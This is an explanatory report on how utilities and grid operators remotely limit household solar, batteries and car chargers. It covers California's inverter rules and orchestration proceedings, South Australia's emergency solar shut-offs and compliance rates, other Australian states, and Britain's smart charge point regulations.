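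If the connection fails, the inverter completes the control it has already received and then returns to its defaults. This favours the owner, because if a repair overruns, the utility can't extend the limit on an inverter it can no longer reach.

The command also restricts more than it needs to, because it limits everything the inverter produces, while the cable carries only the power the house exports. A household that produces 6 kilowatts and uses 5 exports only 1. If the command limits its inverter to 4 kilowatts, the household has to buy 1 kilowatt from the grid, even though its own panels could supply it.

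### When a utility may use the commands

The utility's right to act comes from a separate part of Rule 21, on curtailment and disconnection, not from these technical requirements. It would apply even if the utility had to send someone to the house. The utility may limit or disconnect a customer's system "at any time, with or without notice" in an emergency or to correct unsafe operating conditions. An emergency is an actual or imminent condition that endangers the network. The utility must give "reasonable written notice" when it acts for routine maintenance or repairs, because the system breaks the rules, or because the connection agreement has ended. A customer who asks in writing is entitled to a written explanation.

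This power is in some respects much broader than the German one, with no guaranteed minimum, time limit or payment. A German network operator must first calculate an overload from live measurements, whereas a Californian utility decides for itself, at least initially, whether it faces an emergency. The power is narrower in another respect, because a utility cannot use it to turn down solar panels every sunny afternoon as a cheaper alternative to installing a bigger transformer. Such routine use needs a new rule or the customer's agreement, and most of the current dispute is about which of the two to require.

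### How far utilities use them

The CPUC set up the Smart Inverter Operationalization Working Group to find out what the utilities could do with these inverters. About 110 people from 51 organizations met every two weeks for nearly two years. The group's *Working Group Report* (2024) concluded that utilities still lacked much of what they needed to command inverters in practice. They needed software that could work out the spare capacity on each circuit, send commands, check that devices carried them out and correct those that didn't. The group estimated that this software would take 2 to 5 years to develop, and that communications with customers' equipment and aggregators would take 2 to 10 years, starting with larger sites.

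Those periods begin only once the CPUC decides on the recommendations. If it decided at the end of 2026, utilities would have the software between 2028 and 2031, eight to eleven years after inverters had to be ready. An inverter from 2020 could be near the end of its life by then.

The utilities also needed the inverters less than their engineers had once expected. The Smart Inverter Operationalization Working Group gave low priority to commanding inverters to support voltage, because the utilities said their own equipment could manage voltage. Limits on exports ranked higher, but the group put schedules ahead of live commands. A schedule requires much less of the utility, because the site can follow it without receiving a message at the time.

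Even small steps took time. Utilities limit the size of some solar and battery projects so that they can reroute power through neighbouring circuits when a line is out. A 2021 decision ordered them to pilot an alternative: having projects adjust their operation when the circuit can't take their full output. The CPUC approved the pilots in a later resolution to find out whether the method should be used widely.

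In May 2026 the utilities were still describing pilots and plans. SDG&E told a commission workshop that many uses were unproven at scale, according to the CPUC's *Track 2 Workshop Report* (2026), and SCE presented a programme of gradual development until 2033. Routine commands to household inverters are therefore probably rare.

Requiring the capability early was still reasonable, because adding it in the factory costs far less than visiting hundreds of thousands of roofs to add it later. But a laboratory test shows only that a model could respond when it was new, not how many inverters of that model are still online, with valid certificates and a manufacturer that maintains the link. The utilities will learn this only when they begin sending commands.

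### Limits in return for a connection

Meanwhile, California has been moving towards agreed export limits at the point where a site meets the grid. The working group proposed dividing a site's export capacity into two parts. The site could always export up to a firm limit in normal conditions, and the utility could authorize additional, non-firm capacity when the circuit has room. A site with 4 kilowatts of firm capacity and 6 kilowatts of non-firm capacity might export 10 kilowatts on a hot afternoon, when air conditioners nearby use the power, but only 4 on a mild Sunday. The utility could set the limit below 4 kilowatts in abnormal conditions, which include planned maintenance and both forecast and current emergencies.

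Under this design, most messages from the utility would give permission to exceed the firm limit. If the connection fails, the natural fallback is the firm limit, which is safe for the network. In the repair example, losing contact was risky because the inverter went back to full output.

The group wanted a controller to enforce these limits for the whole site, so a household would no longer have to buy power while its own panels were idling. The same method could cap the power drawn from the grid for car chargers and other loads, but the group expected this to take longer because it needs new tariffs.

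In the simplest version, which is already available, a solar or storage developer can accept scheduled output limits to avoid paying for a grid upgrade, as pv magazine USA's *California allows flexible interconnection for distributed solar storage to avoid grid upgrades* (2025) describes. The utility analyzes the local circuit to determine when the limits are needed. But when the article appeared in September 2025, the state's equipment list contained no controller certified to the required standard, according to Brian Lydic, an engineer at the Interstate Renewable Energy Council. The testing standard had included scheduling for almost a year. California had therefore permitted scheduled limits before certified equipment was available, whereas with inverter commands the equipment had come first.

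In February 2026 the CPUC told PG&E and SCE to set up a similar arrangement for customers who want to draw more power, according to California Regulatory Intelligence's *February 5, 2026 CPUC Voting Meeting Results* (2026). Under this standard "flexible service connection", a customer waiting for a grid upgrade can use power whenever the network has room. As in Germany, customers get an earlier connection in exchange for limits, but California's limits are meant to last only until the upgrade, while a German charger remains controllable permanently.

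In the summer, the CPUC (2026) asked for comments on a wider version intended to make greater use of the existing network. By then it considered the site controllers ready, writing in the commissioner's proposal that the technology and standards had matured over the previous five years. A proposed decision directing the large utilities to offer flexible service connections followed on 20 October (CPUC, *New Filings Week of October 19, 2026*, 2026).

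### What "orchestration" means

A scheduled limit is an agreement about one site. The larger argument of 2026 was about coordinating many sites, which the people involved call orchestration. They call the solar panels, batteries, cars and flexible appliances distributed energy resources (DERs), and the network operator a distribution system operator (DSO).

In March the CPUC's *Ruling on Track 1 and Track 2 Distributed Energy Resources Orchestration* (2026) proposed that each of the three utilities apply separately to develop such a system. The commission defined orchestration as the network operator's coordinated management of these resources. The operator works out what its network needs at a particular place and time, then signals eligible devices to provide it, either directly or through aggregators.

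In joint comments quoted by the CPUC, PG&E and SCE wrote that orchestration "does not mean the DSO controls every DER at all times". The operator would instead send a schedule, a dispatch instruction or, for customers on a pricing programme, price data. It would also keep other resources in reserve in case some didn't respond.

The assurance rules out only constant control of every device, which would be pointless and unpopular, and which no network needs. An owner would want to know whether the utility could command their device on the twenty worst evenings of the year and whether they could refuse, but the assurance leaves both questions open.

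The commission's questions also leave open whether an owner may refuse a command. In March it asked 17 questions about orchestration, on matters such as cost-effectiveness, utility incentives and who should own the equipment. None concerned refusal, though customer protection appears among ten proposed principles. In July the CPUC's *Ruling Issuing Questions on the Distributed Energy Resources Orchestration Workshop Reports* (2026) put another 18 questions to the parties. The closest to this issue asks how utilities should account for customer behaviour when judging how dependable the devices are, which treats the owner's freedom as a forecasting problem. Customers' contracts may still give them a right to refuse, but its strength will then depend on the terms.

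### PG&E's operating envelopes

Ten parties presented at the May workshop. PG&E wanted to turn the needs of its network into operating envelopes, which are changing upper limits on how much power a site may draw from or feed into the grid. Within those limits, the owner or aggregator decides freely.

In its simplest form, the export limit for each of n participating homes on a cable is

E = (C + D) / n

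where C is the power the cable can carry away from the neighbourhood and D is the power that other customers there are using. Take a cable that can carry 100 kilowatts and 25 homes with solar panels. At noon on a hot day the other customers use 50 kilowatts, so each solar home can export (100 + 50) / 25 = 6 kilowatts. On a mild Sunday they use 10, and the limit falls to 4.4. A limit that never changed would have to be 4.4 or less all year. Real calculations are harder because voltage may restrict homes at the far end of the cable first, and the utility then has to choose between equal limits and a larger total.

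An envelope gives the household more choice than a command to a device does. Under a limit of 4.4 kilowatts, one home can store its surplus and another can charge a car, and the utility doesn't need to know which. But the limit is as binding as any other override, and an export limit of zero has the same effect on the grid as switching the panels off. PG&E's outline, as staff summarized it in the CPUC report, contains no equivalent of Germany's guaranteed minimum.

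Customers would keep dealing with aggregators and other companies they already know, which would compete to meet the needs PG&E identified. PG&E would remain responsible for reliability, planning, measurement and the operating limits. It wanted payments tied to the value delivered to the grid, and argued that the programme should lower costs for all customers.

### SCE's case for direct control

SCE argued that variable prices and ordinary demand-response programmes, in which customers agree to use less at certain times, cannot replace direct control on local parts of the grid. When power becomes cheap, every charger on a street can start at once, the effect that worried Germany's regulator, and the new peak can be worse than the one the price was meant to reduce. An operator that controls the chargers can spread the same charging over the night. SCE also expected direct control to help it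 postpone new equipment and connect customers faster.

The argument about local peaks is sound, but it shows only that somebody has to stagger the chargers. An aggregator could do this within a limit the utility sets, and SCE's own design allows for it. SCE's software would send out the network's limits, and other companies' systems would turn them into instructions for particular devices. The proposals from SCE and PG&E are more alike than the phrases "direct control" and "operating envelopes" suggest.

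Both also depend on reliable responses. PG&E wanted resources it could rely on in planning, so that it could sometimes avoid building new lines. Once a utility has decided not to install a transformer because it expects 200 chargers to slow down, an owner who overrides the command leaves the neighbours worse off. The savings from orchestration therefore create pressure to stop people from refusing. A utility could enrol more devices than it needs to allow for refusals, but paying for the extra devices would use up part of the savings.

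SDG&E was the most cautious of the three. It wanted aggregators to promise a certain performance and take responsibility for delivering it. It opposed a compulsory communication protocol and fixed deadlines for the rollout.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, preferred to influence exports through prices. In its example, a household would receive 25.37 cents for each kilowatt-hour it exported between 2 and 8 p.m. and pay 1.85 cents for each one it exported when solar power was abundant. Using a battery to shift 10 kilowatt-hours of exports from the hours of abundant solar power to the 2-to-8 p.m. period would leave the owner $2.72 better off, ignoring energy lost in the battery. But because owners could ignore the price, a utility couldn't count on it to protect a particular cable.

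### Who should run the marketplace

CalCCA represents California's community choice aggregators, local public bodies that buy electricity for residents while the utility runs the wires. The aggregators objected to giving the utilities exclusive authority over dispatch. CalCCA asked the CPUC to consider an independent marketplace operator first, and pointed to the wholesale market, which a body independent of the utilities already runs.

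The concern is a conflict of interest. A private utility earns a regulated return on the lines and transformers it builds, but usually not on payments to customers for using less power. If it also decides when flexibility is needed and who provides it, it has a reason to favor building a new transformer. The commission acknowledged part of this problem in March when it asked whether utilities should keep a share of the savings from orchestration. SDG&E didn't endorse the idea and suggested leaving it to a separate proceeding.

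An independent marketplace would still depend on the utility to supply network limits, because only the utility knows in detail how its cables are loaded. CalCCA's members have interests too, since they run flexibility programmes that would compete in such a market. They also worried that relying on IEEE 2030.5 would raise costs for aggregators, and thought that OpenADR 3.0, a protocol designed for coordinating groups of devices, might suit a market better.

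The Utility Consumers' Action Network (UCAN), a consumer group, proposed that the whole state share a register of devices, a hub for exchanging data and a platform on which utilities would buy flexibility. It thought these could be running within 18 months. A register would help prevent two buyers from counting on the same battery, and CAISO, California's system operator, could use it to see which devices exist. In its March ruling, the CPUC noted that CAISO still had limited information about batteries, cars and controllable loads in homes. But a register of controllable equipment would also be useful to an attacker, and PG&E asked for limits on detailed location data.

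Universal Devices, a home-control company, warned that with three separate utility systems, manufacturers would have to connect to each one, and a customer's equipment might stop working with the programme if they moved to another utility's area. The company also pointed out that millions of installed thermostats, water heaters and other devices use older protocols that cannot connect to the proposed system. Rule 21 required new inverters to be able to take commands, but most of the appliances that utilities now hope to use never had such a requirement. The company said that even for inverters, some vendors were adopting non-standard versions of the protocol, including one from Australia, where network companies send homes flexible export limits.

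The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the CPUC, thought the process was premature. It wanted the commission to decide how to measure costs and benefits before the utilities filed any applications. It also suspected that customers might already have paid for some of the necessary technology through earlier rate increases.

### The October order

By July, the debate had shifted to whether three applications made sense. The Clean Coalition, a non-profit that promotes local renewable energy, argued in its *Comments on DSO Workshop Reports and DER Orchestration* (2026) that a common statewide design should come first. Its *Reply Comments on DSO Workshop Reports and DER Orchestration* (2026) added that utilities shouldn't be allowed to treat the framework as optional.

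In October the CPUC ordered PG&E, SCE and SDG&E to propose a common framework for managing resources such as batteries and electric cars, instead of the separate applications it had planned in March (Martucci, 2026, *California orders utilities to develop joint DER orchestration framework*). It also told the utilities to consider flexible demand "more explicitly", which one regulator thought could shorten the wait for connections.

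A joint framework should spare manufacturers from building three versions of each product. But the three utilities will write the first draft, which gives them considerable influence over the terms of a system they want to direct. Once they have agreed on a design, CalCCA will find it harder to win its case for an independent operator.

The order calls for a proposal, so it doesn't itself create new authority to command inverters. CPUC staff told the May workshop that utility applications typically take 12 to 18 months from filing to a final decision. If the framework requires such an application, the existing emergency clause and customers' own agreements will probably remain the main grounds for commanding inverters until at least 2028.

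### SB 913 and the companies that dispatch devices

The legislature may change who sends commands sooner than the CPUC does. In 2026 the governor approved bills that let customers earn money when their batteries, electric vehicles and appliances relieve the grid, according to Canary Media's *Newsom finally says yes to virtual power plants*. A virtual power plant is a group of such devices that an aggregator runs as one power station. SB 913, the new state law on virtual power plants, has opened a market, but regulators still have to implement it, according to Allsup's *What will it take to open California's market to more VPPs?* (2026).

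In such a market, an aggregator with customers' consent and a buyer for their flexibility can dispatch devices for its own commercial reasons, without waiting for the utility to identify a problem on the local network. It can't dispatch devices in households that haven't enrolled. The utility will still need a way to prevent profitable dispatches from overloading the local network, and PG&E wants to use operating envelopes for this.

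Payment also depends on measurement. Suppose a battery delivers 5 kilowatts on an aggregator's command just as the household's air conditioner starts and draws 3 kilowatts. The utility's meter shows a change of only 2 kilowatts, so the aggregator appears to have delivered less than half of what it promised. A separate reading from the battery shows the full 5. *California utilities, aggregators and customers to benefit from new DER laws* (Martucci, 2026) reports that one aggregator called such device-level data the "keystone" for getting value from several devices behind one meter. The owner could also use these readings to check what each command did, if the rules let the owner see them. The aggregator could learn a good deal about the household from them too, such as when the car is at home.

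## Australia: rooftop solar can be shut off in an emergency

On 14 March 2021, grid companies in South Australia shut off the solar panels of thousands of homes, something California's utilities are still planning to do. They did it because the state was drawing too little power from the large grid. The rules that let them control many of those systems were less than six months old.

These rules cover the electricity a household produces. When the panels are shut off, the house draws from the grid instead, so nobody loses heating or light. The rules are otherwise harsher than Germany's, because the command can cut a system's output to zero and the owner gets no payment.

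### Who gives the order

Since 28 September 2020, anyone who installs solar panels in South Australia has had to name a company that can switch the system off remotely. The law calls this company the "relevant agent". The rule also applies when the owner of an older system replaces a major part such as the inverter, unless the replacement is under warranty. According to the Government of South Australia, the owner must authorize the agent in writing, and the network operator, SA Power Networks, may not connect a system that has no agent. The agent may charge for its service. When a house gets a new owner, the agent must ask that person for authorization.

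When AEMO, the system operator, decides that demand is too low or soon will be, it instructs ElectraNet, which runs South Australia's transmission lines. Clause 4.8.9 of the National Electricity Rules lets AEMO instruct a registered company to do whatever AEMO considers necessary to keep the system secure. ElectraNet then instructs SA Power Networks, which contacts the appointed agents who send the signal to the inverters. AEMO's instruction sets a level of demand without naming houses, and SA Power Networks works out how much solar power to remove.

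The owner has to pick an agent from an approved list, and the agent's job is to carry out lawful orders, even though the word "agent" suggests someone who looks after the owner's interests. SA Power Networks is on the list, so some owners have authorized the same company that passes on the order to carry it out.

The Government of South Australia's 2020 *Consultation on the Proposed Remote Disconnection and Reconnection Requirements* acknowledged that the state already had emergency powers over generators. But owners of rooftop systems would have had to switch them off by hand, which is too slow and too hard to coordinate. The remote link let the state use its existing powers on systems owned by hundreds of thousands of people.

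### What has to happen first

Low demand alone is rarely an emergency, because South Australia's surplus power can flow to Victoria as long as the main transmission link is working. At one point on 8 March 2026, rooftop solar supplied 108.5 percent of the state's demand (Parker 2026, *How South Australia became a rooftop powerhouse*). SA Power Networks (2025) lists a record demand of minus 205 megawatts, meaning homes and businesses were sending power back into the main grid.

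The danger comes when that link is down, or when one more fault could break it. South Australia then has to be able to run alone, with enough demand to keep essential power stations above their minimum output. A fault could also knock out a large generator and many rooftop inverters at once, and AEMO wants to keep that combined loss small enough for the grid to survive.

Since the events of March 2021, AEMO has issued public warnings at three levels. Level 1 means it forecasts a risk and is looking for alternatives to curtailing rooftop solar, such as recalling lines from maintenance. Level 2 means it has begun to use these alternatives. Level 3 means grid companies are curtailing rooftop solar.

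These notices go to the electricity market, and few households are likely to see them. AEMO can also issue them after it has acted. WattClarity (2022), a website that follows the market, reproduced a level 2 notice that AEMO issued at 11:34 on 14 November 2022 about action it had taken at 11:30.

### The first use, on 14 March 2021

AEMO's *Maintaining operational demand in South Australia on 14 March 2021* (2021) describes the events of that day. A storm in January 2020 had brought down transmission towers in Victoria, and crews were moving a line from temporary towers to permanent ones. During this work, one more fault could have separated South Australia from the rest of the grid. AEMO had therefore set a minimum demand of 400 megawatts. When it allowed the work to begin on 12 March, it expected demand to stay above 500 megawatts.

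The demand that the large grid has to meet is roughly

D = U − S

where U is what customers use in total and S is what rooftop solar supplies. On the afternoon of 14 March, a Sunday, customers were using a little over 1,450 megawatts. Clouds over Adelaide cleared, and rooftop solar climbed to about 1,109 megawatts. That left around 350.

| Market time | Demand | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 524 MW | ElectraNet warns SA Power Networks that an instruction may come |
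| 13:43 | 393 MW | Demand falls below 400 MW and stays there |
| 14:05 | 347 MW | Demand reaches its lowest point |
| 14:20 | 350 MW | SA Power Networks activates appointed agents |
| 14:31 | 370 MW | AEMO instructs ElectraNet to keep demand above 400 MW |
| 14:34 | 370 MW | ElectraNet instructs SA Power Networks, which then uses its other methods |
| 14:43 | 403 MW | Demand is back above the minimum |
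| 15:55 | 600 MW | AEMO cancels the instruction |
| 16:45 | 825 MW | All solar systems are back on |

*Market time is half an hour behind Adelaide's clocks in March.*

SA Power Networks cut about 71 megawatts of solar output in three ways. Appointed agents disconnected 14 megawatts. The company switched off another 17 at large installations it can control through its own network equipment, and cut the remaining 40 by raising the voltage.

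The figure of 14 megawatts is probably too high because it is the total rated capacity of the disconnected systems, which rarely produce that much. SA Power Networks now multiplies rated capacity by 0.73 to estimate real output, which would give 10.2 megawatts. This may explain why pv magazine's *South Australian rooftop solar switched off in search for stability* (2021) reported about 10 megawatts.

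AEMO gave its instruction 48 minutes after demand had fallen below the minimum, because its procedure relied on forecasts that kept predicting a quick recovery. SA Power Networks could see the actual demand and activated the appointed agents 11 minutes before AEMO's instruction. AEMO praised this as proactive, but an appointed agent's authority depends on a lawful direction, and at 14:20 ElectraNet had told SA Power Networks only to prepare. AEMO has since changed its procedure so that low actual demand also triggers an instruction.

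The shut-off also lasted longer than the public was told. According to pv magazine, AEMO said it had asked for demand to stay above 400 megawatts for one hour from 15:00 local time. The instruction stayed in force for 84 minutes. Systems that the appointed agents disconnected at 14:20 could not reconnect until SA Power Networks lifted its order at 16:15, almost two hours later.

### Raising the voltage

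More than half of the reduction came from SA Power Networks raising the voltage at its substations until some inverters cut out by themselves. This method doesn't need an appointed agent, an internet connection or any message to the house.

This affects owners who installed their panels before September 2020 and never appointed anyone. The company chooses the substation, but each inverter's settings and position on the cable largely determine whose solar shuts off. The company sends no individual commands that owners could check later. It estimated the 40 megawatts from rated capacity and the share of inverters that had cut out in field trials.

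Raising the voltage is quick and works on a large scale, but it affects every appliance in the area. AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) warns that frequent use can harm customers and their equipment, and recommends it only when there is no other way left to control solar. In 2021 SA Power Networks used the appointed agents first because it had never tried them and wanted to keep proven methods in reserve. It has since changed the order to direct control of large systems first, then appointed agents, then voltage.

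If raising the voltage isn't enough, the network operator has to disconnect whole neighbourhoods that are sending power into the grid. Everyone on the affected line then loses electricity, including people without solar panels. The best argument for a working remote shut-off is that the alternatives affect more people and are much less precise.

### Later uses and yearly tests

A more serious emergency followed on 12 November 2022, when severe weather knocked out transmission lines and cut most of South Australia off from the main grid (Riesz, *Operating a power system on 100% distributed resources*). The state ran on its own until 19 November. According to AEMO's *South Australia Separation Event* (2023), rooftop solar had to be curtailed by about 400 megawatts on six of the seven days. On two of those days AEMO expected to need more curtailment than the existing methods could deliver, and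 it used special procedures. Raising the voltage provided at least two thirds of the reduction over the week.

On 15 February 2024, two days after a major transmission failure in Victoria, SA Power Networks stopped exports from homes with flexible export limits, a newer kind of connection. There seem to be no reports of later emergency use. If that record is complete, grid companies have used this authority in actual emergencies on eight days since the rules took effect in September 2020. The South Australian government had told owners to expect interruptions of a few hours on a few days a year.

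Tests now affect more people than the first emergency did. SA Power Networks ran its first large test on 22 August 2024, with about 40,000 customers. Its *Testing our capacity to respond to a system security emergency* explains that it did not tell installers until that morning so that the test would resemble a real emergency. The company tested again in August 2025, and its test on 25 August 2026 included around 100,000 homes, according to Heynes's *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia* (2026).

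In the 2026 test, each system was to be off for less than an hour and lose about 1.5 kilowatt-hours on average, according to SA Power Networks' *Have you noticed a short disruption to your solar today?*. That much electricity is worth less than a dollar to a household. The company advised customers to check their inverter or app the next day to make sure the system had come back on.

### How many systems responded

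The tests were needed because many systems did not respond correctly. In November 2022, only 30 to 40 percent of the systems with appointed agents did, and some of those had probably just reacted to the higher voltage. In the August 2024 test, the share was about 49 percent. Some providers reached 80 to 90 percent of their systems and others only 10 to 30 percent, and each provider's performance was fairly consistent from one event to the next.

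AEMO traces much of the failure to the hurried start. Installers didn't have to prove that a new system could receive a command, so nobody knew how many had been set up properly. Some of the companies' computer platforms couldn't handle thousands of commands at once. Each command also went out only once, so a house whose internet connection was down at that moment never received it.

Newer schemes check each system at installation, but this doesn't solve the whole problem. The share of systems that respond is

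share responding = c × r

where c is the share that installers set up correctly and r is the share of those that react on the day. In mature schemes c is about 0.7 to 0.8 and r about 0.7 to 0.85, so between 49 and 68 percent of systems respond. At 60 percent, an operator that has to remove 400 megawatts needs systems producing 667 megawatts under its control.

A correctly installed system can stop responding when the owner changes internet provider or the manufacturer updates its software. AEMO wants systems to respond within about an hour, but devices from four manufacturers took one to three hours, and some took six. On 14 March 2021 demand fell by about 50 megawatts in a quarter of an hour.

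No rule requires manufacturers to keep their servers reliable, even though grid companies now depend on those servers in emergencies. One Victorian network company drafted an agreement committing manufacturers to a level of service, but found it had no legal way to make them accept it.

Network operators have more influence over installers. SA Power Networks rates them with a traffic-light system and raises the required standard over time. An installer must show that enough of its systems work before it can keep connecting new ones. Getting more than 80 percent of systems with flexible limits to pass the test took 20 months and a good deal of staff time.

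### Flexible export limits

Since July 2023 SA Power Networks has been replacing the appointed-agent method with flexible export limits, a form of operating envelope. New customers choose between a fixed export limit of 1.5 kilowatts per phase and a flexible one. The flexible limit is up to 10 kilowatts per phase most of the time, but it falls to 1.5 when the local network is full and can fall to zero when the whole system is in danger. The company expected to offer this choice to all new solar customers from July 2025.

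If a single-phase house has panels that can produce 7 kilowatts while the household uses 1, it can normally export the other 6 through the flexible connection. The fixed connection limits exports to 1.5 kilowatts, so 4.5 are wasted. In an emergency, the flexible connection stops the exports, but the panels still supply the house. If an appointed agent shut the panels off completely, the household would have to buy the kilowatt it uses from the grid.

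The varying limit therefore makes full shut-offs rarer. It reduces congestion on local cables without shutting off anyone's solar, and in an emergency it lets households keep using the power they generate. AEMO would also like to be able to stop systems from generating altogether. The same protocol can send that order, but as of mid-2025 nobody had tested this on a large scale.

Most people choose the flexible connection. AEMO put the share at 85 to 90 percent, and by October 2025 SA Power Networks had approved 27,000 customers and reported a share of 95 percent. This is weak evidence that owners are comfortable with remote control, because the alternative is a constant export limit of less than a third of the 5 kilowatts per phase that new systems could always export before the change.

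The February 2024 emergency gave the first evidence of how well flexible limits work. Systems in the areas where customers had the choice were producing only 11.1 megawatts, because the programme was new. Homes were using 2.2 megawatts of that, which the limits were not meant to reduce. The shut-off removed 4.9 of the remaining 8.9 megawatts, or 55 percent. Of that reduction, 4.1 megawatts came from systems that followed the command and 0.8 from systems that had lost contact and dropped to their fallback setting of 1.5 kilowatts.

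Most of what remained came from faulty or unfinished installations. Systems that had never passed the installation test exported 2 megawatts, and systems that had passed but didn't respond exported 0.8 megawatts. Another megawatt came from customers who had chosen the fixed limit but were exporting more than it allowed. Only 40 percent of fixed-limit systems kept to their limit at the time. SA Power Networks then began including compliance with the limit in its installer ratings, and by June 2025, 97 percent of these systems complied.

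### What other states have adopted

In July 2024 Australia's energy ministers agreed that by the end of 2025 every mainland state on the main eastern grid should be able to shut off rooftop solar in an emergency. The states have chosen different methods.

| State | Start | Systems covered | How the command arrives | Share set up correctly, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia | September 2020 | All new systems | Appointed agents, now mostly flexible export limits | Over 80% of those with flexible limits |
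| Western Australia | February 2022 | New and upgraded systems up to 5 kVA that earn payments for exports | From the electricity retailer, mostly through a cloud platform | 75–82% |
| Queensland | February 2023 | New systems of 10 kVA or more | A signal along the power lines | 59% of inspected systems, after repairs |
| Victoria | October 2024 (October 2023 above 200 kVA) | New systems | Mostly from the network company's server, over the internet | 70–80% |
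| New South Wales | Planned for 2026 | Systems up to 200 kW | Over the internet, as in Victoria | None yet |

Western Australia, which has its own grid, runs the most thorough tests of emergency solar shutoff. Under its Emergency Solar Management scheme, Synergy, the company that sells power to all households there, can shut off rooftop solar remotely. The command stops the panels completely, unlike South Australia's flexible limits. Owners must accept this control to be paid for the power they export. Synergy tests every system twice a year with AEMO and the network operator, and tests selected manufacturers' systems every month, but only 70 to 75 percent of correctly installed systems respond.

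Like South Australia's flexible limits, Victoria's rules use an Australian version of IEEE 2030.5, the standard California uses. The network companies send the commands themselves, without an appointed agent. About a tenth of customers have no internet connection and are exempt, but they must accept a low fixed limit. Within nine months, 70 to 80 percent of Victoria's installations were correct, a level other states had taken two or three years to reach. Victoria could draw on South Australia's experience, and installers, network companies and the government met regularly to sort out problems.

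Queensland went back to ripple control, which uses a device beside the inverter to switch it off. The device doesn't depend on the internet or a manufacturer's server. But each signal disconnects every participating system connected to the same substation, and someone has to visit a house to find out whether the device works. By May 2025, about 71 percent of the systems that needed a device had one, and only 26 percent of those passed their first inspection. Most household systems don't need one because they are smaller than 10 kilovolt-amperes.

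New South Wales missed the ministers' deadline. In mid-2025 its government planned to start in 2026, with a single website where installers would register systems and show that they work. The Australian Capital Territory planned to use the same model.

AEMO has urged the states to act quickly. Its *Supporting secure operation with high levels of distributed resources* (2024) puts the lowest safe demand on the eastern grid at about 4.3 gigawatts, or as much as 6.8 gigawatts during unexpected outages. Annual minimum demand has been falling by more than 1.2 gigawatts a year. For October 2025, AEMO estimated that Victoria might have to shut off 957 megawatts of rooftop solar in a severe emergency but could shut off only 577 megawatts unless more systems were set up correctly.

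### The dispute over the first shut-off

A month after the scheme was first used, Kuiper and Blume (2021) argued in *Blunt Instrument* that it was rushed and poorly supported by evidence, and that it offered solar owners no payment. They wrote for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a think tank that favours renewable energy. Blume was also president of the Smart Energy Council, an industry association with an interest in solar sales. AEMO doesn't seem to have answered them directly, but its November 2021 incident report and later studies address several of their points.

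Kuiper and Blume put the loss on 14 March at about one Australian dollar per household, or A$12,500 in total. They objected on principle, arguing that small generators should be paid when AEMO calls on them as emergency reserves, as large ones are. AEMO had compared the shut-off to load shedding, in which grid companies cut customers off because supply is short. Kuiper and Blume answered that a paid reserve exists to make load shedding less likely, and that there should be an equivalent for solar. AEMO's incident report doesn't discuss payment.

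They were right that the state rushed the rules. The state published its proposal at the end of June 2020 and closed comments on 10 July. The rules took effect in September without a published estimate of their cost. AEMO had recommended trials in May, but none took place. A trial would probably have revealed the missing installation checks and overloaded servers that left more than half of the systems unresponsive in 2022.

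The evidence for the threshold is harder to judge. Kuiper and Blume complained that AEMO had set the 400-megawatt minimum without outside review and hadn't calculated how likely or how harmful a failure would be. AEMO's own report partly supports them, since the system stayed secure throughout the hour when demand was below 400 megawatts. AEMO explained that conditions were better than the worst case it had planned for, and that demand would have fallen to about 300 megawatts if nobody had acted. It has since replaced the fixed minimum with one calculated from forecast conditions. A safety margin can be sensible even if it proves unnecessary on a particular day, but an independent review would have given owners more reason to trust this one.

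Kuiper and Blume also doubted that this was a last resort, because the trouble arose during planned maintenance. AEMO replied in effect that by the afternoon it had no other choice. Bringing the line back would have taken two and a half days, and the wind farms AEMO might have turned off were already idle because prices were negative. That is a good defence of the order, but it doesn't settle whether the maintenance should have gone ahead that week. AEMO now requires forecast demand to be at least 100 megawatts above the minimum before it approves such work. With the old minimum, the threshold would have been 500 megawatts. The forecast for March 2021 was higher, so the extra margin alone would not have prevented the shut-off, but AEMO has also added a limit on forecast solar output.

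The critics now look too optimistic about how quickly the risk would fall. They expected a second transmission link to make it negligible by about 2024, so they wanted a temporary measure. But AEMO's estimate of how much rooftop solar South Australia might have to shut off in an emergency doubled from 426 megawatts in October 2023 to 857 megawatts two years later. SA Power Networks has, however, since made the critics' preferred remedy, a varying export limit, its main method for new systems.

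## Schemes that let the household refuse

In Britain, a company may delay car charging to help the grid, but the law requires the charger to let its owner overrule the delay. South Australians with rooftop solar can't refuse an emergency shut-off, and Germans who install a large heat pump or a car charger have to accept reductions as a condition of connecting it. Many American electricity companies offer customers with smart thermostats a contract with a right to refuse similar to the British one. In August 2022, a company in Colorado suspended that right on a hot day, when its customers most wanted to use it.

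### Britain's car chargers

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* came into force on 30 June 2022 in England, Scotland and Wales. A new charger for a home or workplace must be able to exchange information over a network and to change the speed or timing of charging in response to a signal. It must also come with preset charging hours that avoid the peak, which the regulations define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays.

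That leaves 123 of the week's 168 hours. Someone who plugs in at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday and keeps a preset that starts charging at 10 p.m. waits four hours. A common 7-kilowatt charger can then deliver 70 kilowatt-hours by 8 a.m., enough to fill many electric cars from empty.

When the owner first uses the charger, it must offer a choice of keeping the preset hours, setting others or having none. The owner can change or remove the hours at any time. A driver who has to leave again at 8 p.m. can therefore remove the preset hours and charge at once, without asking anyone or giving a reason.

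The main exception is for chargers sold with a demand-response agreement, under which a company shifts the owner's charging to suit the grid. Such a charger may follow the agreement instead of the preset hours, as long as the seller's statement of compliance describes the arrangement. But it must still let the owner overrule the company's commands, and the clause has no exception for emergencies. The clause governs how the charger works, not what the company pays, so a contract can make it expensive for the owner to refuse but can't take away the ability to do so.

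Owners can also check how much electricity the charger used and for how long, using a measuring system listed in the government's summary, *Regulations electric vehicle smart charge points*.

The preset helps the grid only if most owners keep it. Each charger must be able to add a random delay so that they don't all start together at 10 p.m. The owner can overrule this delay too.

### Heat pumps and home batteries

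The government wants to extend this approach to other equipment. *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, a draft from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), would replace the charger rules and also cover home batteries and most electric heating, including storage heaters, hot water cylinders and heat pumps with a heat output of up to 45 kilowatts. The draft excludes air-to-air heat pumps, public chargers and rapid chargers. The peak hours would stay the same. The new charger rules would start six months after the regulations become law, and the heating and battery rules would start on 31 December 2027.

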